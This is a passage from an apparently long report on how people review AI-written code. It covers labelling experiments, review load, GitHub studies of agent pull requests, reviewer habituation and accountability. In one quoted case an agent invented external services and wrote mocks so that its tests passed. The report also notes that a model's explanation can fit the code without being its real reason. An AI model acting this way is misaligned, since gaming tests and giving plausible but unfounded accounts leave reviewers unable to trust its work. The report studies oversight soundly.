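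Studies of students are more favourable to labelling code as machine-written. Rahman and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues gave 28 students AI-written code to check and repair, and that telling them where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that it also increased their mental workload, and that the code fragments were short. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when a label attributed the changes to a machine, but the label referred to an automated repair tool that predated language models.

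These experiments show no sign that professionals review code less carefully when they know AI wrote it. They seem to spend longer looking at it, or to behave much as usual. It is unknown whether the extra time helps them find more defects.

### The missing comparison

Studies that label human-written code as AI-written keep the code the same so that any difference in the reviews must come from what reviewers believe about who wrote it. They therefore can't measure how reviews change when AI-written code contains different mistakes from human-written code.

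AI-written code probably contains different mistakes from human-written code. Cotroneo and colleagues found that AI-written code was more prone to unused constructs and leftover debugging code, while human-written code had more maintainability problems. Improta and colleagues sorted static analysis warnings about Python code by type. More than 56% of the warnings for human-written functions concerned interfaces between parts of a program, and the distribution for the models' functions was clearly different. Warnings aren't confirmed defects, but these differences make it unlikely that human-written code labelled as AI-written is a good substitute for code that an AI wrote.

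Basili and Selby's experiment showed that reviewers find some types of defect far more easily than others, so a change in the mix of defects can lower detection even if reviewers behave as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers find 60% of easy defects and 20% of hard ones. They would find 40% of the defects in human-written code if half were easy, but only 30% of those in AI-written code if a quarter were easy. An experiment that changed only whether code was labelled as AI-written would show no difference, and a company might wrongly conclude that its reviewers were equally effective on both. To get back to 40%, reviewers suspicious of AI would have to be a third more likely to find each type of defect. The true mix could instead make defects in AI-written code easier to find.

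The table sets out what each experiment varied and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | What varied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | Whether a model's postcondition was correct; the comment | Correct judgements, confidence, time |
| Zi and colleagues | Whether a model's code was correct, its complexity and its comments | Correct predictions of its output |
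| Pădurean and colleagues | Whether a bug was the model's own or planted | Repairs after a failing test |
| Tang and colleagues | Whether students knew that AI had written the code | Checking and repair |
| Singh and colleagues | Human or AI label; complexity | Acceptance of correct and incorrect revisions |
| Khojah and colleagues | AI label or none | Eye movements |
| Butler and colleagues | AI disclosure; seniority of the author | Ratings and number of comments |

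None of these experiments, nor any other study in the overview by Rahman and colleagues, compares how well professionals find defects in code that an AI system actually wrote with how well they find them in code that people actually wrote. That comparison is central to knowing whether human review works less well on AI-written code.

To compare how often reviewers catch defects in human-written and AI-written code, researchers could collect tasks that both developers and current coding agents had completed. They would keep the versions that compiled and passed the tests but still had real defects. Professionals would then review the code as usual, without any hint that it contained a defect, and the researchers would count the share of defects they found. Telling only some reviewers who wrote each change would separate the effect of the code from the effect of the reviewers' beliefs about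 its author.

The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Researchers need roughly 390 independent chances to find a defect in each group to distinguish a 50% detection rate from a 40% one by the usual statistical standards, and somewhat more if each reviewer contributes several. In the Microsoft experiment, all 447 engineers reviewed all the code, which contained eight planted bugs. That gave 3,576 chances to find a bug, about half of them with the AI disclosure. If the engineers' comments show which bugs they noticed, the researchers could use the existing data to work out whether the disclosure changed the share found.

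## What happens to review when AI multiplies the volume of code

Suppose a team changes 4,000 lines of code a week and has 20 hours to review them. Its reviewers must read 200 lines an hour, the speed above which Krutauz and colleagues counted a review as rushed. If AI tools raise the team's output to 2.09 times what it was, there are 8,360 lines to review. The reviewers can read 418 lines an hour, find another 22 hours, or keep to their old speed and leave 52% of the lines unread. In general,

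review hours × lines read per hour = share of lines read × lines changed

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured a 2.09-fold rise in pull requests per developer at a software company. That figure understates the extra reading, because the average pull request also got longer and the number of developers grew. The company had more reviewers too, but the paper's averages imply that each one faced roughly 2.4 times as many changed lines as before.

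### A million lines in 11 days

Some changes are too large for anyone to read in full. In May 2026 the developer Jarred Sumner used a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time.

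At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours, or 67 working weeks, to read that many lines. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines and would take about 5,000 hours to read. To finish within the 11 days, a person reading around the clock would have to cover 3,800 lines an hour.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests instead. They check what Bun does from the outside, so he could run the same tests on the old and new versions. A single run on Linux makes about 1.4 million checks. He merged the port once every test had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed himself that the tests were really running. Two more copies of Claude had reviewed each change. They saw only the diff and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that these reviewers were catching discrepancies. He was mostly reviewing the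 process that produced the code, and when he saw a recurring mistake, he usually changed the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. It had fixed them all. One came from a pair of lines that looked almost the same in both languages. Simplified, they were:

```
assert(add_file(f) == expected)          // Zig
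debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)   // Rust
```

In Zig, the program always adds the file and then checks the result. In Rust, the compiler removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the released version, including the call that adds the file, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version but failed for users. A reviewer comparing the two lines would see the same operation in the same place, and would catch the mistake only if she knew this Rust rule and noticed that the program needed the call.

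The figure of 19 doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many regressions remain. Bun was also an unusually good candidate for this approach, because the old program defined the correct behaviour and a large test suite already described it. A team that asks an agent for a new feature usually has neither. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model, so an outside count of the regressions would be more credible than his own.

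### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Most pull requests are small enough to read, and several groups have used public GitHub records to study whether people read them. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full pull request histories of projects that use coding agents. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests also merged several times faster and attracted less discussion, even per line changed.

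In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by humans.

These results depend on how researchers classify the developer who invoked the agent. She could count as the code's first reviewer, because she didn't write it, or as its author, because she asked for the change and probably wants it merged. The table shows why this matters, using rounded figures from Agarwal and colleagues in the middle row and illustrative figures in the other two.

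| Who examined the change | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 46% | 64% |
| Only the invoking developer, or the human author | 40% | 22% |
| Nobody | 14% | 14% |

People reviewed 46% of the agents' pull requests if the developer who invoked the agent counts as the author, and 86% if that developer counts as a reviewer. The rate for human pull requests was 64%. For defect detection, the 46% figure seems the better guide to how often a second person looked at the code, while the 86% figure is closer to how often anyone did.

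Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem with AI reviewers in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. They examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents from the public dataset AIDev, all in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these pull requests, 61% had no review. Among those that did, 59% were reviewed only by AI systems and 10% only by people.

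That sample includes many projects in which hardly anyone reviews anything. To make a fairer comparison, the researchers also looked only at projects that had both kinds of pull request. Their counts for those projects give three different answers to the question of whether agents' code gets less review:

| Share of pull requests with | From agents | From people |
|---|---|---|
| Any review, human or AI | 71% | 65% |
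| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
| Human reviewers only | 6% | 17% |

People were about as likely to take part in reviewing an agent's pull request as a human's, but about 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI system, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error. On human pull requests, the figure was under 2%. After excluding these commands and messages to other automated tools, Duma and colleagues counted about 0.43 human comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human pull request. Those counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm".

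The number of comments is a risky measure of reviewers' attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, the opposite of what Agarwal and colleagues reported. The paper suggests that reviewers engage more actively with agents' work, but they may just be giving the agents more instructions.

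A few very productive developers can also distort the averages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and counts a pull request as reviewed if somebody other than its author formally reviewed it. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. If one developer merges 90 unreviewed changes while nine colleagues merge ten reviewed changes each, half of the changes are unreviewed, although only one developer in ten skips review. The share of changes that are unreviewed is more informative about how many defects reach users, even though the share of developers who skip review better describes the team's habits.

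*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that a person and an AI system had written together. Projects approved those from developers with little ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For purely human pull requests, outsiders' changes took longer to merge. Of the merged pull requests written jointly with AI, 79% had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

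### Whether reviewers become more lenient

Individual reviewers can become less strict even as a project reviews more of its agents' pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev data, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. With the reviews divided into ten stages of experience instead, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

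Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The size of the agents' changes also stayed about the same. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people who have approved many harmless changes start approving by reflex. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

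That evidence doesn't separate habit from justified trust. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would find less to object to, so they would approve more of it and write fewer comments without reading any less carefully. Developers did update the agents during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. They found that approval followed a reviewer's experience rather than the date, which counts somewhat against better agents as the explanation. But experience and date are hard to separate for any one reviewer, because experience grows as the months pass, and half of the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern from the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

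The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, probably because pull requests waited longer in a queue.

Yu's finding of weaker oversight and Agarwal's finding of stronger oversight are compatible. Yu's data stop in July 2025, about when the unreviewed share in Agarwal's data began to fall from its high level. Yu's group also measured how often reviewers approved changes, while Agarwal's measured whether changes were reviewed at all. Projects may have started requiring reviews while individual reviewers started approving changes with little scrutiny. Neither dataset records how many defects the reviewers caught.

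### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied a company that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

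The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share that had any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those percentages to the growth in volume gives an approximate picture of where the extra pull requests went:

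| Human review | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, for the same period |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before because there were more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved about twice as many without comment. The number of changes that no person had reviewed grew about ninefold. An automated reviewer looked at 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

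These counts don't measure how closely people read, but reviewers who suddenly have twice as many changes and comment on no more of them than before are probably reviewing less thoroughly.

The company didn't review faster either. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the time within which nine in ten were finished rose from about 63 hours to 114 in 2025, and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered sooner, largely because more changes skipped human review. Towards the end of the period, the company began to accept some changes on an AI system's approval.

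Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written changes less closely than other changes. Within the same month, and for the same developer, AI-written changes were about as likely to have a human review as other changes of similar size. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a merge. The *Comprehension Audits* paper similarly found that, across its 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. Longer or more repetitive changes could account for part of that fall, but both results suggest that a large increase in AI-written code makes review shallower for all code. A team that reviews only AI-written changes more closely could then miss more mistakes in the code its developers write themselves.

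This is the best evidence so far for Monperrus's prediction that people can't keep up with agents if they have to approve everything. But it comes from a single company, which measured success by merged pull requests. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output. According to the Carnegie Mellon theory, such choices decide the outcome, so evidence from one company that made one set of choices can't refute it.

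### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly even with much less human review. Counting reverts is a common way to look for bad changes that got through. The company's merge rate also stayed fairly steady, drifting from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence of quality because lenient reviewers merge bad code too.

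The number of reverts can grow even when their share of all changes stays the same. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 changes include 10 reverts and 3,100 include 31. At the company, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The number of faults in a program, rather than the share of changes that were faulty, affects its users and any patients whose treatment depends on it.

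Reverts also count only the defects that somebody has noticed and chosen to deal with in this way. Roughly,

reverts as a share of changes = share with a defect × chance of noticing it × chance of undoing the change

Suppose 5% of changes have a defect, developers soon notice 40% of these, and they revert half of those they notice. Then 1% of all changes are reverted. If 10% of changes have a defect but developers soon notice only 20% of these, the revert rate is still 1%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is plausible. People who have read less of the code may take longer to trace a failure to its cause. They may also revert fewer changes, because an agent can write a fix within minutes.

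He and colleagues therefore also looked for later bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra fixes look like a sign of a busy developer rather than a faulty change. Bug fixes per developer also grew about 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Some of that growth may be because AI tools write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise.

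The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that quality did not drop suddenly. If the company had begun to merge code that broke its product every day, somebody would have reverted it. The evidence is much less informative about defects that appear only under rare conditions. The researchers had no data on incidents or confirmed defects, and they say they can't rule out a decline in quality.

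### Issues that stay in the code

Another approach is to look for problems in the code itself, whether or not anyone has complained. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.7% of the issues introduced in 302,579 AI-written commits remain in the code. The figures of 24.2% and 304,362 commits, which are also in circulation, appear to come from an earlier version of the paper.

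An issue in this study is a warning from a static analysis tool. The researchers took commits in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript that carried an explicit trace of one of five AI assistants. They ran the tools on the code just before and just after each commit, and attributed each new warning on a line the commit changed to the AI. They also checked whether the warning remained in the latest version of the project.

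| Kind of issue | Number introduced | Share | Common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell (hard to maintain) | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every error without distinguishing between them |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using a variable that doesn't exist |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building a file path from unchecked input |

So most of the 22.7% is code that is untidy or hard to change, rather than code that gives wrong results. About 9% of commits introduced at least one issue. Four-fifths of the correctness issues were undefined variables, which a free tool can report before a person sees the change. Such a tool usually wouldn't flag a wrong formula or a missing requirement.

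The survival rate also has weaknesses. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 86% of the warnings concerned real issues, and the label for whether an issue had survived was right about 85% of the time. Issues counted as resolved if developers had deleted or rewritten the file, even if nobody had noticed them. Liu and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison, so 22.7% could be better or worse than usual. They cite earlier work in which code smells that people introduced also lasted a long time. They did not record whether anyone had reviewed the commits.

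They found that the AI assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. If this is typical, a project that uses AI assistants heavily could become tidier but less secure, and a reviewer who judges by tidiness would overestimate its security.

Serious issues weren't always fixed sooner than minor ones. In one project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day because an automated check had flagged it. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, an agent wrote code that passed an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainers took 42 days to fix it.

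### Vendors' claims about defects and incidents

The most alarming figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, claims that AI-written pull requests have about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. If it counted issues per pull request, larger changes could explain much of the difference. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, 1.6 times the median of 41 for other pull requests. Reviewers would still have more problems to find in each pull request, but the AI wouldn't necessarily be making more mistakes per line.

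According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, a New Relic survey of technology leaders in the United States found close to twice as many critical problems in running AI-written code as in human-written code that colleagues had reviewed. Yet leaders rated the AI-written code as better when developers submitted it, praising its clean structure and consistent style. This fits the idea that plausible-looking code misleads reviewers, but the survey collected leaders' impressions, and New Relic sells software for monitoring running programs, so it has a commercial interest in concern about failures after release.

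The comparison also isn't a fair test of who writes better code. The human-written code had been through peer review, whereas most teams in the survey said they often released AI-written code without checking it line by line. Even if the ratio is accurate, the missing review could explain some or all of the difference.

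## Shared context and accountability when the author is an AI system

A developer changes an infusion pump's low-battery alarm so that it waits three seconds before sounding. When her reviewer asks why, she explains that the battery voltage dips for up to two seconds whenever the motor starts, which sets off false alarms. She had first tried a lower voltage threshold, but real warnings then came too late. The diff shows only the delay, but after the conversation the reviewer also knows its purpose, the option the developer rejected and the measurement the delay depends on.

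The author and reviewer now have shared context, meaning that both know the change's purpose, constraints and rejected alternatives. If a coding agent had added the delay, the developer submitting it might know none of this. She can ask the agent, which will probably say that the delay filters out brief dips in voltage. That is a sensible reason, but the agent may have no measurements of this pump and may have followed a pattern common in similar programs. If the dips last four seconds, the explanation is still plausible but the false alarms continue. A model's explanation can fit the code without being the reason the model wrote it that way. The reviewer therefore has to reconstruct the intent and check it against other evidence, such as the voltage data.

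### What reviewers use besides the diff

Reviewers say they rely heavily on knowing the author. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what influences their initial trust in a pull request. For human-written pull requests, 78% chose the author's track record and 60% the author's experience. For AI-written pull requests, 57.5% chose the expertise of the person who prompted the system, and only 32% chose the reputation of the AI tool.

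The person who wrote the prompt is a partial substitute for an author. When the author was human, 72.5% of respondents considered that person's familiarity with the relevant part of the program, compared with 44% who considered a prompter's. This makes sense, because even a developer who has maintained a program for years can't apply what she knows to code she hasn't read. About 71% of respondents said they asked for clarification of difficult logic in human-written changes, compared with 50% for AI-written ones.

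Some reviewers also take an author's effort as evidence. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, a game developer said that when a person writes strangely complex code, he assumes they had a reason to go to the trouble. The same complexity in an AI-written function looks odd to him. That assumption can make a reviewer too generous to a human author, and it has little basis for an AI system, which can add complexity with almost no effort.

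Missing context can hide a serious error even from tests. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, quote a developer whose agent invented external services and then wrote mocks, which stand in for real services during tests. The code and tests therefore agreed. A colleague who knew which services the company used could have rejected the change at once, but a reviewer who saw only the diff would have found a consistent design.

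### Prompts and other records

The prompt is one possible substitute for the author's reasons. Of the 14 reviewers in the eye-tracking study who said they had used it, five treated it as a requirement, seven as documentation and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the tool had followed the instructions. Those who treated it as documentation used it to work out what the code did.

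One of the prompts asked for a formula to convert a Celsius interval to kelvins. A rise of ten degrees Celsius is also a rise of ten kelvins, so the function correctly returned intervals unchanged and added 273.15 only to temperatures. However, its description gave the output unit as Fahrenheit. A reviewer could notice this contradiction by comparing the description with the prompt, but the prompt didn't show whether the rest of the program passed intervals or temperatures to the function. A mistake there would shift a reading by 273 degrees.

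Treating the prompt as a requirement also has a risk. If the developer asked for the wrong thing, the reviewer may approve faulty code because it matches the prompt. In the pump example, a prompt that said "wait three seconds before sounding the alarm" would confirm that the developer asked for the delay, but it wouldn't justify the delay.

Khojah and colleagues didn't score defect detection, so it is unclear whether the prompt helped. They also wrote the prompts themselves. Real prompts might be more informative, especially if the record shows why a developer corrected the agent several times, but they might also be much longer. An agent's log can include every file it opened and every failed attempt, and reading it leaves less time to review the code.

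Explanatory comments brought no overall benefit in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, and a plan or design record written by the agent might not help either. Such a record would be more useful if it included something the reviewer could check independently, such as a link to the voltage measurements. Rahman and colleagues propose an experiment to compare a bare AI label with a package of evidence tied to the project, and measure how many defects reviewers find and how long they take.

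### What reviewers say they demand

The survey by Rahman and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what reviewers want instead. The same team also published *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), about whether an AI-written change deserves a review at all. Both papers report the same sample, including the same number of discarded answers, so they evidently describe one survey, and agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

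Although 78% of the respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, their answers are stated judgements, not observed behaviour. The question about human authors always came before the matching question about AI, on the same page, which may have encouraged people to report a difference.

Asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it, respondents gave quite different answers for the two kinds of author:

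| Main reason to approve | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55% |
| The explanation is good enough | 16% | 9% |

The drop for explanations could be due to chance. The other two changes are large and suggest that reviewers want to understand AI-written code for themselves before they approve it. But when asked how they check difficult logic, fewer respondents said they simulated AI-written code in their heads (46%) than human-written code (56%). More said they ran or inspected the tests for AI-written code (65%) than for human-written code (52%), and more said they rewrote part of the logic to check it (20.5% against 11%). They may reason by experimenting with the code, or their answer about critical cases may describe a demanding ideal that they don't always meet.

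The average number of checking methods was nearly the same for human authors (3.0) and AI (2.9). Most respondents had said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, so they apparently meant different evidence or stricter use of the same checks. Their reported interest in tests fits an older eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, which, according to Khojah and colleagues, found that reviewers shifted their gaze from code to tests when a patch was labelled machine-generated.

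*Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked people how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it passed all the automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight types of change.

| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Refactoring that supposedly changes no behaviour | 52% | 20% |
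| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Concurrency (operations that overlap in time) | 12% | 11% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap between colleagues and AI systems is largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. This is probably because the reviewer has to take the author's word that nothing else changed. About half of the respondents would take a colleague's word, and a fifth would take an AI system's. Hardly anybody would accept security-sensitive code from either without an explanation. The true gaps may be smaller than the table shows, because the question about AI referred to additional *human* explanation and the question about people didn't.

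Before reviewing an AI-written change, two-thirds of respondents wanted it to pass the automated tests, 57% wanted a clear description and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason to postpone a review, chosen by 65%, was a vague, generic AI-written description. Descriptions used to give some indication of how much care the author had taken. A model can now write a fluent description of a change that nobody has examined, so reviewers look for signals that are harder to fake. For changes from newcomers, 82% gave great weight to a professional response to initial feedback, but only 23% to an active GitHub profile.

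### Three separate duties

Rahman and colleagues' respondents mostly held a person responsible for AI-written code and wanted that person to be identifiable. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing AI-written code for 29% of them, twice the share for human-written code. The researchers also asked which kind of missed defect felt more like the reviewer's failure, but their paper doesn't report the answers.

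The submitter, the reviewer and the organisation have different duties, and a project can meet one while neglecting another. The submitter's duty is to understand the change, test it and answer for it later. Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, collected in September 2025 by searching for "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI-generated content. Many of the developers they quote endorse this norm for submitters. One developer asked some colleagues whether they knew what their submitted code did. They didn't, and the pull request was rejected. Others complained that they were the first person to look at the code, or that the submitter was using them to write the next prompt.

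These posts show what reviewers resent but not how common the problem is, because searching for an insult mostly finds people who use it. The posts are also more than a year old. A submitter's confidence in their code isn't a reliable check. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

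The reviewer's duty is to judge the change on the evidence and reject it if she can't. This duty doesn't replace the submitter's, and both people can fail at once if each assumes the other has understood the code. In the pump example, the submitter might expect a reviewer who knows the battery to object to a wrong delay, while the reviewer assumes that somebody measured the dips.

The organisation decides how many changes each reviewer receives, who reviews which code and what counts as good performance. One developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues described a team with six reviewers and 30 pull requests a day, or five per reviewer. Another mentioned reviewers who refuse to review changes of 500 lines or more. If all five pull requests were close to that limit, reading them at 200 lines an hour would take each reviewer about 12 hours a day. A manager who sets this workload has made careful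 review impossible, even if the reviewers have promised it.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats organisations as one of three influences on automation bias, alongside users and technical design. A company that measures its developers by merged pull requests, as the one in He and colleagues' study did, rewards reviewers for approving quickly, so it would be unfair to hold only the reviewers responsible for the defects they miss.

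### What open-source projects require

Hora and Robbes found written AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. This means about 6% of the 1,000 projects had a written rule that contributors must disclose AI use. A later study of 281 policies found a similar pattern.

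Some projects restrict or reject AI-generated contributions because they worry about quality, accountability or where the code came from. Others accept them but require the contributor to understand, test, disclose and maintain the result. A ban saves reviewers' time if contributors obey it, but reviewers often can't prove that AI wrote something. The second approach is easier to apply in a review, because a maintainer can ask the contributor to explain the code and judge the answer, whether or not AI wrote it.

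Disclosure alone does less. It tells the reviewer that the usual assumptions about the author may not hold, but it doesn't tell her why the alarm waits three seconds. A statement of responsibility identifies whom to ask. Respondents to the survey wanted both more often for AI-written changes:

| Most useful information to receive with a change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement of intent and constraints | 70% | 48% |
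| Which parts AI generated and which a person edited | 12% | 36% |
| A statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change | 16% | 34% |
| The name of whoever will maintain the code | 14% | 13% |

Fewer people chose intent for AI-written changes, which is odd because about 30% of those who found such changes harder to approve complained of unclear intent. The questionnaire asked for only two choices, so the new concerns may have displaced intent. Or respondents may have expected the statement to be machine-written and doubted that it would help. The last two rows show that respondents chose a claim to understand the code twice as often for AI-written code, but chose a name by itself no more often.

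Respondents wanted rules that went further than most existing policies. A third of the 171 usable proposals would require evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database migration. About 15% would send risky changes to a specialist or another responsible person. In the pump example, rules like these could require battery measurements and approval from an engineer who knows the alarm system.

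Projects have also become stricter in practice. In the study of 281 policies, closing pull requests aggressively was the most common countermeasure. But when individual reviewers were asked about a newcomer's change that they suspected was low-effort AI output, only 13% said they would close it because it looked unedited, and 56% said they would first ask the contributor to show that they understood it. Reviewers may overstate their patience, or projects that receive hundreds of such changes may not have time to be as patient. Stricter handling also hurts honest newcomers. Afroz and colleagues, cited in the same paper, estimate that one-time contributors' merge rate is 18% lower than it would otherwise have been.

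### Whether accountability makes people check more carefully

Many defenders of human review assume that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. Most of the direct evidence comes from aviation research in the 1990s, which studied two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid raised no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. A code reviewer risks an omission error by approving a change because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong, and makes a commission error by accepting an agent's mistaken explanation.

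The usual citation on accountability is an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which participants did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automated systems.

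The participants in the experiment were accountable for getting things right, either in their decisions or in the task as a whole. A developer whose manager asks only why a code review took so long is accountable for speed instead. Nothing in the experiment suggests that this would make her look harder for defects, and it could easily make her less thorough.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) reported less encouraging results from an earlier experiment, in which making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, similarly reported on people who perceived themselves as accountable. These findings about felt accountability are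 weaker than they may seem, because careful people could be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. All three studies come from the same research group.

Accountability for accuracy can reduce overreliance on a machine, at least in a laboratory, but telling experienced professionals that they are accountable may change little. This evidence supports only limited conclusions about code review, because none of the participants reviewed code. A pilot in a simulator also faces the consequences of a missed warning within minutes, while a defect in a program may stay hidden for years after its reviewer has changed jobs.

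The design of review tools could also weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that accountability could decline if a computer system diminishes its user's sense of moral agency. She was writing mainly about military systems, but a tool that displays "no issues found" beside a large approval button might have a similar effect on code reviewers.

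### A signature without understanding

If a reviewer has neither the time nor the knowledge to judge a change, her approval mostly determines who gets blamed when the change fails. That approval could also make the software less safe, because managers may see a complete record of approvals and conclude that somebody has checked everything.

Defenders of accountability can reply that having to sign for a change affects what people do beforehand. A submitter who knows she will have to explain the delay has a reason to measure the voltage dips before she asks for a review, and a reviewer who has to answer for the change has a reason to refuse it. In the survey, 20% said they would approve a human-written change with a note about a part they couldn't verify in time, but only 5.5% would do so for an AI-written one. If people behave as they say, named responsibility affects which changes they approve,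 as well as who is blamed afterward.

This reply works only if the reviewer is in a position to refuse to sign off. She needs time to read, enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer, and a manager who won't punish her for delaying a release. Without these, the objection is right, and adding a second signature won't help.

The content of the signature also matters. Rahman and colleagues argue that a declaration of ownership isn't enough, and that submitters should say which claims they checked personally, what evidence supports them and which questions remain open. Compare two statements that could accompany the pump's alarm:

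- "I take full responsibility for this change."
- "I measured the voltage on 20 pumps. The longest dip was 2.1 seconds. I haven't tested batteries more than three years old."

If the first is wrong, a reviewer can't discover it before an accident. The second gives her a number to compare with the delay and a gap to ask about. Writing the second may also help the submitter, as thinking aloud seemed to help the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's follow-up study.

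Baltes and colleagues found developers who already use a spoken version, in which the submitter explains the code to colleagues in a meeting. This is slow, so few teams could do it for every change. For software in a brake controller or an infusion pump, it would be a fairly easy way to find out that nobody understands the code.

### What the team stops knowing

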